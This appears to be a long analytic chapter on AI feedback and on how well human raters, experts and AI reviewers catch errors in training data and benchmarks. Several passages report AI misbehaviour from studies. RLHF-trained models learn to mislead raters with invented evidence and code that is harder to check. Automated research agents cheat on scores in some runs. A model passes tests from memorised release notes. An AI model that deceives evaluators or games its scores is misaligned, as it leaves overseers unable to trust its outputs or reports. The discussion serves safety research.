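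SynthSentry tries to estimate contamination from the text alone, using vocabulary, rare phrases and how closely the predictions of several small models agree. In a small fine-tuning test, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and removing more text than was contaminated risked discarding good data. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only whether a person wrote a text, not whether it was true.

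## The view that AI feedback can replace human raters

Developers who keep human data in the training set must still decide how to judge the new outputs that each generation adds. Increasingly, they use a language model, whose judgements replace human ones as the training signal. This is called AI feedback, or RLAIF when it is used for reinforcement learning.

Supporters of AI feedback have a good case. A language model can apply the same written instructions to every output, including the many that nobody has time to read. If the instructions turn out to be wrong, developers can rewrite them and relabel the data without recruiting raters. Judges should also get better as language models do. A model's remaining mistakes may become harder to spot with each generation, but a judge that improves at the same pace could still catch them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022)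 make this conditional on the judge keeping up with the abilities of the model it supervises and remaining aligned with the developers' goals.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels saying which outputs were harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would often comply with harmful requests. The method has six steps:

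1. The researchers give the model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. They ask the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16. The critique points out that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer. The researchers repeat the critique and the rewrite until they have four revisions per prompt.
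4. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model picks the better one according to a random principle.
6. They fit a reward model to these choices and to human labels for helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful anyway. Skipping the critique made almost no difference with the larger models.

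People still wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the 183,000 harmful prompts, and they provided all of the roughly 135,000 helpfulness labels. The AI judge provided only the harmlessness labels.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, but the comparison was uneven. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it had asked workers simply to choose the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the final test, it told them to prefer answers that explained the model's objections. The workers therefore judged the human-trained model by a standard that its labels didn't reflect. AI feedback does make it easier to change the standard, since rewriting 16 principles takes much less work than collecting a new set of labels.

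AI feedback didn't prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the model scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, but a person had to notice the problem first.

The experiment also says little about factual errors, which are harder than insults to recognise from the text alone.

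### AI labels against human labels

In the original comparison of human and AI labels, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained one set of models on human preference labels and another on labels from a language model, PaLM 2 Large. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation and giving harmless ones.

For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that each answer was better. On the summaries and helpful answers, it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers fitted a reward model to these probabilities and used it to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People evaluated the results. The baseline in the table is the same small model before reinforcement learning.

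| Human verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

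Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on both human and AI labels for the summaries. The model trained with it beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, so adding the AI labels brought no improvement. They suggest that other combinations might work better, such as training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards. The AI labels may have added little because they covered the same dataset that people had already rated.

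The judge agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs, about as often as people agree with one another (73–77%). Agreement fell to 63% when the researchers used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, which supports the idea that better models make better judges. Yet a model trained on the small judge's labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. In another test, an improved prompt raised agreement only from 76% to 78%, but people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time. Agreement with human labels is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful a judge will be, and it can't show that a judge is better than people, because any departure from the human label counts as a mistake.

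Most of these comparisons measured overall preference rather than accuracy. When the researchers read the summaries, they found a few cases in which the human-trained model had made something up, such as the writer's age, and the AI-trained model had not. A blind test on 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify a judge's biases, and recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

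Parity after one training run doesn't show that errors stay bounded over many generations. In the earlier example of repeated selection, a reward advantage of 0.1 raised a false answer from 10% of outputs to 94% after fifty rounds. A judge with that bias would choose the false answer over the correct one only 52.5% of the time. That is close to the 52% preference that the study couldn't distinguish from an even split, so a test of this size could miss a bias that would eventually make most outputs false.

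### Scoring answers directly

A reward model goes stale as training proceeds, because it learned from the answers of an earlier version of the model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried leaving it out. In direct RLAIF, the judge reads each new answer during training and gives a probability to every score from 1 to 10. The reward is based on the average:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|y,x), for i from 1 to 10

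If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 6, the average is 7.2. The researchers then rescale the average to between −1 and 1.

With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, training on its scores directly beat the baseline on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% when a reward model was first fitted to the same judge's labels. On helpful answers, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same model being trained. People still wrote the scoring instructions and evaluated the finished models, but they no longer labelled any training examples.

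### Preferred but less correct

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a model using ChatGPT as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the model's answers more often after training, but the share of answers that satisfied them fell by 4.58 percentage points, equivalent to 11 answers on a test set of 240 prompts.

Li and colleagues attribute the preference gains mainly to style and the drop in satisfaction to less correct and truthful answers. People who checked samples of the judge's labels found that it had picked the better answer 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48%, no better than chance, on multiple-choice questions. It favoured detailed, attractive answers, so the reward model learned little about correctness.

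To fix this, they gave the judge the standard answers. It first sorted the responses to each problem into correct and wrong, with every correct response ranked above every wrong one. It then ranked the correct responses by their reasoning, while the wrong ones counted as ties and didn't affect one another's scores. The judge's accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. Satisfaction ended 2.08 points above the starting model's, a difference of about five answers, although extra training on harmful prompts may have contributed.

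The judge was a version of GPT-3.5, and current models are far better at mathematics. But the same problem could occur wherever a judge doesn't know the answer, and the fix here was information from outside the model. Many public datasets include standard answers, but people may have to write them for private data.

### One model as writer and judge

A self-rewarding model produces its own training data and judges it, so improving the model can also improve the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 grading examples. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

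The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and they trained the next model on these pairs using DPO. The first model in the table had only the initial fine-tuning, so the results cover two rounds of self-judging.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
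|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Humanities, writing and other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Natural Questions (short factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

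As training progressed, GPT-4 rated the model's answers more highly, and the model got better at predicting human rankings. The researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. But the model's scores on factual questions and school mathematics fell in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark results as roughly stable and think any drop may reflect training prompts that had little to do with these skills.

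The grading instructions may also have contributed, since they award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness. Answers more than doubled in length, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped the model in comparisons.

The gains in preference continued through the third model, where the experiment ended, though Yuan and colleagues expect them to level off eventually. *CREAM* (2024) reports that in smaller models, of about 7 billion parameters, the gains can diminish after several rounds, and suggests that accumulating bias in the rewards may be the cause. Its method gives less weight to preferences that change between successive versions of the model. This should reduce erratic errors, but not a bias that both versions share, because such a bias produces consistent preferences.

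Other researchers have tried to strengthen the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) has the model grade its own judgements as well as its answers, and adds a control on length. This brought the judgements of Llama 3 8B Instruct closer to those of people and GPT-4. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions of the method did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

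One variant dispenses with grading altogether. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. Putting this reward into the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with the current model as the reference and τ = 1, gives

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)²

so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives a treaty's wrong date 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong date's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the right date had started at 60%, it would have gained just as quickly. This kind of self-reward makes a model more consistent, which helps only where it is already more often right than wrong.

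Training on a model's own outputs can also fail when the judge isn't a language model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a program graded code written by Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), penalties for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent this decline. Replacing a biased judge with an accurate one doesn't guarantee stable training, so developers still need to test the model separately and know when to stop training.

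### Grading against a rubric

A judge that gives a single score for overall quality can reward style. Rubrics make this harder by dividing the judgement into separate criteria for each prompt. Lambert dates their rise to late 2024 and 2025 and reports meaningful gains in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

Typically, one language model writes the rubric, often starting from a general one for the subject. A judge then scores each answer against the rubric. In the instructions for science rubrics that Lambert reproduces, a rubric has 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria carry weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes carry negative weights.

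The way developers combine the criteria can change which answer scores highest. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis, 3 for clear reasoning, 2 for completeness and 1 for brevity. A polished answer with the wrong diagnosis could score 6 out of 11, while one that earned only the points for a correct diagnosis would score 5. Under the science instructions, omitting an essential fact invalidates the answer, but a simple weighted sum wouldn't enforce that. An expert could improve the grading of every answer to the prompt by fixing this rubric once, which is a much better use of the expert's time than ranking the answers one by one.

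### What developers still leave to people

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe a mixture of human and AI feedback, though developers disclose few details. In his September 2026 edition, Lambert describes how several of them work:

- Anthropic continues to use Constitutional AI in training Claude and has updated the principles.
- OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult its written safety and behaviour policies, a close relative of Constitutional AI.
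- NVIDIA combines human preference labels from the data company Scale AI with feedback from language models for its Nemotron series.

Lambert thinks a new project should start with AI feedback, but expects larger ones to add human feedback eventually. Some research favours sending the hardest items to people and the rest to an AI judge, especially when the goals include reasoning as well as chat. However, he knows of no study that has worked out the best balance across a broad range of tasks.

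This division of labour works better when more of the judge's mistakes are among the items that people check. Suppose an AI judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 100 wrong. People then relabel the 200 pairs it was least sure about, which include 60 of the mistakes. If they get 90% of the 200 right, 20 mistakes remain there, plus the 40 that the judge made with confidence. The total falls from 100 to 60, but even perfect raters couldn't bring it below 40. Having people also label a random sample of the other 800 pairs would at least let developers estimate how many mistakes those contain.

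Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If so, human mistakes are easier to average out. Three raters who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time, and nine reach it 90% of the time. Asking one AI judge nine times won't remove a bias that it shows every time. But the rule understates human bias. Human ratings appear to have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery and to the evasiveness of Anthropic's early assistant, and more ratings of the same kind would probably have made both problems worse.

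### Automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude did much more than label data. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and trained other models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour (Anthropic, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, 2026). The technical report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

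Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers were agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Another agent reviewed their code to stop them from training on the test data or copying a stronger model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and then a separate program reported the scores. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

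The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and Chen and colleagues found that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their performance.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the conditions favored the automated researchers. According to Diario TI, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 proposals. Each had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after submitting it, while the automated researchers saw their scores, made many attempts and kept the best. The study's authors caution against treating the result as a direct comparison of human and AI scientific ability.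 A later check also found behavior classed as cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, including repeating a method to benefit from lucky variation in the scores.

In a further test, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The fix it chose closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full process. An earlier experiment was less successful. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method, which Claude had developed on small Qwen models, gave a statistically insignificant gain of 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4.

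The August results suggest that AI systems can repair a known fault without a person labelling examples or designing the fix. But the agents could improve their methods only because researchers had already identified the ten failures and built benchmarks to measure them. If no benchmark measures an error, the agents have no score to improve, and the error could pass into the next generation along with the fixes.

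## How often raters and experts catch the errors

People can find errors that no benchmark measures, provided they recognise them. Medicine is a good test of this because physicians already have to review machine-written notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 31.5% for the share of US hospitals that have deployed generative AI in clinical work. The text it generates stays in patients' records, which developers may later use to train medical models.

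### Medical reports without a checker

The study, from January 2026, simulates this loop with nobody correcting the text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and very small language model, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports by radiologists. The model wrote the same number of new reports, and its successor learned from those alone. By the fourth successor, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. The sample of reports the researchers examined no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, but still mentioned pneumonia, enlarged hearts and effusion (a build-up of fluid).

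A second kind of model could look at 9,781 real X-rays but learned what to write about them from its predecessor's reports. The images didn't prevent the decline. By the fourth successor, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique, and the model mentioned consolidation, oedema or an enlarged heart in under 10% of the cases where they were present. The rate at which reports declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented content stayed at about 20%, so the extra damage came mainly from omissions, which are hard to spot in a report that reads normally. (The figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, contradict each other. In one passage, detection falls to 30%, while in another the model reports the condition in 95% of all images.)

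Two board-certified physicians edited 100 machine-written discharge summaries until they considered them clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version from each of four model generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation they were reading. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from its successor, and about 88% from the two models after that.

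The evaluation by He and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that human review fails in practice because fluent but unsafe text can get past a hurried reader. The physicians evidently noticed that the later summaries were bad, since they rewrote nearly all of them. The researchers didn't count the errors the physicians missed or test whether they would miss more under time pressure. They also didn't use the physicians' corrections in training, so the study can't show whether physician review would have stopped the decline.

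The researchers did test three other remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 reports per generation:

- Mixing in real reports helped most. With no real reports, the fourth successor's perplexity on real text was 211.5. It was 8.2 when real reports made up 25% of each training set, and 6.2 when they made up 75%.
- Generating up to five times as many synthetic reports made matters worse, with a perplexity of 346.6.
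- An automatic filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones. With 25% real data, it more than doubled the surviving vocabulary, from 43 words to 93, but hardly changed the perplexity.

These results favour retaining human data. The paper recommends mandatory sign-off by a clinician but does not test it. To test it, researchers would have to train one sequence of models on the summaries the physicians corrected and another on the same summaries uncorrected.

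### What experts missed in their own tests

Benchmarks show more directly what experts miss, because experts check the questions before release and other people sometimes recheck them later.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing another 12. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the changes affected problem statements as well as the procedures for evaluating answers, so the share of problems with a wrong answer may be well below 42%.

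SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix real software faults and tests check the results. Because the original SWE-bench had too many bad questions, OpenAI had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 for the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail unless the model happened to choose that name. Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified now labels it "Flawed".

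OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

These rates don't apply to ordinary training data, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. Broken tests make models fail, so they are far more common in a sample of failures than in the benchmark as a whole. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of SWE-bench Verified if the other 362 were all sound. Some of those 362 may have faults that don't stop a model from passing.

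The material is also unusually difficult. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, whereas people can check many of the answers in a training set in minutes. And a flawed question doesn't necessarily add false statements to the training data. If a test is too strict, it rejects good solutions, so the developer loses data but the next model learns nothing false. A test that checks too little is worse because it accepts faulty programs.

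The audits are more relevant when developers use tests like these to reward a model in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one task, the model recalled the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem statement left out. Rewarding that solution would have taught the model to rely on memory rather than write better code.

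*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" contained flaws. All of this evidence makes it hard to believe that expert verification catches every error, even when several experts check each item, but it doesn't establish how many errors remain in ordinary data.

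### Wrong answers that persuade

People who rate model outputs often have only minutes to do it, while expert reviewers of benchmarks usually have time to think. RLHF also trains the model to win the raters' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes the raters' job harder. Its models are small and dated, but its design is unusually good because the researchers knew the right answers and used real raters.

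In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

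The researchers trained the question-answering model, based on Llama 2 7B, with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers to the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences collected on the public Arena website. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
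|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. Their comments suggest this was because the question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

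Even if raters had accepted every correct answer, the breakdown point for the Arena reward would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.59, compared with 0.5 with no verifier. The rates before RLHF are nearly as worrying as the increases, because raters were already accepting more than 40% of the wrong answers to questions.

The time limit explains much of this, since few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The benchmark's own answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer these questions when they aren't hurried. The programming result also partly reflects the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated shallow checking because their raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The Arena result is the hardest to dismiss, since nobody designed those preferences for the experiment and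 developers train on data of that kind.

The experiment covers a single round of RLHF. If later rounds have the same effect, labels will become less reliable with each generation, and the errors raters miss will be the persuasive ones.

### Correcting the data instead of the model

Ye and colleagues look for a better way to use unreliable raters. A developer can use a preference label to train the model, as in DPO, or to choose which of two answers goes into the training set. In the second case, the correction is in the data for every later model trained on that set.

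Their method, iterative label refinement, starts with a set of demonstrations, some of them wrong:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't just repeat the errors it learned.
3. Show the supervisor the old answer and the new one, and ask which is better.
4. Replace the old answer if the new one wins, starting with the choices the supervisor is most confident about and changing no more than 15% of the set per round.
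5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the revised set, and repeat.

In most of the experiments, a smaller language model served as the unreliable supervisor. It wrote the original demonstrations and made the comparisons. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe answers to instructions, and the models being trained had 7 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations produced a model that was better than its supervisor but much worse than one trained on correct answers. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. Refining the data gave larger gains in all four combinations of task and model.

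DPO's problem was the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model learned to exploit the supervisor's mistakes when the penalty was weak, but couldn't move far enough to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the demonstrations when the penalty was strong. DPO worked well when Ye and colleagues replaced the supervisor with one that always chose correctly, so the failure depends on the quality of the feedback.

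The supervisor's choices also mattered for refinement. Performance got worse when the researchers replaced a share of the demonstrations in each round without using them. This result helps the argument that poor checking beats none, because the checker made real mistakes over several rounds rather than the random ones that theorists often assume.

Ye and colleagues say that the data will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. That is right when the old and new answers are equally likely to be the better one, but the bar moves when they aren't. Suppose only the old answer is right for a share u of the prompts the supervisor compares, and only the new one is right for a share v. If the supervisor picks the right one with probability c, the data gain cv correct answers and lose (1 − c)u, so they improve only when

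c > u/(u + v)

If the old and new answers are each the only right one for the same share of prompts, a rater choosing between them has to be right more than 50% of the time to improve the dataset. If the old answer is the only right one for 30% of prompts and the new answer for 10%, the rater has to be right more than 75% of the time. A rater accurate enough to improve a bad dataset may therefore damage a good one. Accepting only the rater's most confident choices should help, as long as those choices are more accurate.

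The researchers repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and took 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. A rater later replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Refining the data over two rounds again beat DPO when GPT-4o judged the final models. The workers accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round, perhaps because the easy corrections had run out or the answers had become harder to judge.

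This result looks more hopeful than Wen and colleagues' because the task was easier. Ye and colleagues note that their human comparisons behaved most like the reliable comparisons in the simulations, so people could apparently still compare short answers to everyday instructions in under a minute. The two studies also trained their models differently. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and it is an open question whether refining the data would also beat RLHF with a separate reward model, which Wen and colleagues used for question answering.

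### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Raters often disagree, as they did in Lee and colleagues' summary experiment. Voting can reduce the mistakes they make independently, but shared mistakes are worse because the raters' agreement makes a wrong verdict look reliable.

Wen and colleagues report two figures that make it possible to separate these for the programming task. The correlation between different raters' judgements was 0.63, while the correlation between a rater's judgement and whether the program was actually correct was only 0.49. If the raters had nothing in common except some ability to recognise correct programs, the correlation between two of them would be about

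0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

The rest of their agreement must come from something else that they all responded to, such as readable code or success on simple tests.

This limits what extra raters can add. If the raters are equally good, the average judgement of n of them has a correlation with the truth of

0.49 × √n / √(1 + 0.63(n − 1))

The figure is 0.58 with five raters and would be 0.62 with an unlimited number. If their mistakes had been independent, five raters would have reached 0.78 and a large enough group would have been almost perfect. These results come from ten students judging one kind of program, so the exact values won't carry over to other tasks. But any developer with a sample of items with known answers can make the same calculation before paying for more raters.

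Agreement among experts needs the same caution. The two physicians in He and colleagues' study agreed fairly well on how much of each summary to rewrite, with a reliability score of 0.705 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could have reached that score while finding different errors or missing some.

Raters share some mistakes because they favor what people like to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Adding raters with the same inclination would only have made the result look more certain. This inclination also seems to have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

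Raters can also share mistakes because they use the same language model. Suppose two of the three people rating an answer paste it into the same chatbot and report its rating. The majority rating is then the chatbot's. If the chatbot is also the model under review, the model is in effect rating its own answers. Ye and colleagues used attention checks to screen out careless workers, but a chatbot would probably pass such checks. Asking for brief reasons wouldn't help much either, since chatbots are good at writing them. Supervised sessions, or planted items that common chatbots are known to get wrong, would be more informative.

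Even an attentive and independent rater can't find an error that isn't visible in any single output, such as the owl preference in the subliminal learning experiments. That preference passed only between models with the same base model, so developers can guard against it by generating training data with a model built on a different base. But the common practice of restarting each generation from the same pre-trained model leaves them exposed. Testing the successor's behaviour is the better check, because the trait shows up there.

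### Help from AI reviewers

People no longer have to check for errors alone. AI reviewers can run code, compare documents and examine every item, leaving people to decide the doubtful cases. OpenAI argues that this has made flaws in evaluations easier to find than they were even a short time ago.

An AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found errors that expert mathematicians had missed when they vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. The corrected version followed a month later.

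The audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a better idea of how AI and human reviewers compare. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two separate ways. In one, AI agents inspected the software, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing the AI analysis, a sensible precaution against deferring to it.

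The agent-led review classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249. If the engineers were right, the agent-led review missed at least 49 broken tasks, or about a fifth. The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which are the tests most likely to let errors into training. The engineers named these as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-led review did so in 4.1%.

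False alarms seem to have been uncommon. The engineers did not count 37 of the 286 flagged tasks (about 13%) as broken, and even these were doubtful cases, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the first filter had flagged, not the other 445, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. The audit also didn't compare the same engineers with and without AI help, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the help adds.

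A reviewer that works well on a faulty benchmark may also be much less useful on cleaner data. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items. The table shows what it would do with 1,000 items.

| Share of items that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

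At the lowest error rate, people would have to reject three flags for every one they accept. They might start dismissing flags too quickly, or delete sound material to be safe. If the false alarms fall mainly on rare diseases or unusual but correct solutions, deleting the flagged material would remove the cases that successive model generations are already most likely to lose.

Other aids have failed on subtle errors. Wen and colleagues tried using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when their RLHF-trained models were wrong. The same technique had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF. An aid that finds planted errors may therefore be no use for finding the errors that ordinary training produces.

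The most reliable aid is in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a programming language called Lean. This spares people the laborious work of checking proofs in ordinary language, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because otherwise Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong claim. For a recent set of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from an existing project and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 have passed Epoch's initial review, but Epoch warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

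## Whether AI judges share the errors of the models they judge

An AI judge has usually been trained on much the same text as the model it judges, so it may have learned the same mistakes. The proof checker Lean doesn't have this problem because it checks proofs by applying fixed rules.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of items. If its judge misses 20% of those errors, and the misses are unrelated to which errors the model makes, wrong answers that get past the judge make up 2% of all items. If the judge shares the model's errors and misses 80% of them, they make up 8%. If the judge accepts every correct answer and the developer discards the answers it rejects, errors make up 2.2% of the remaining data in the first case and 8.2% in the second.

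The same judge might miss 20% of the mistakes in a test set of another model's answers but 80% of those in the data it is supposed to filter. A developer who ran only the test would expect to remove four-fifths of the errors but would remove one-fifth.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from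 different companies and had different designs.

Comparing models with random picking makes their agreement on wrong answers look more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. That doesn't help a developer much, since the judge will still miss a tempting error, whatever makes it tempting. Faulty answer keys are a better reason to doubt the measured overlap in errors. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the right answer together, and the leaderboard will count their agreement as a shared error.

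Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. Across generations, such a judge could penalise a new model for correct answers on exactly the facts where that model had improved.

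Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity after allowing for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

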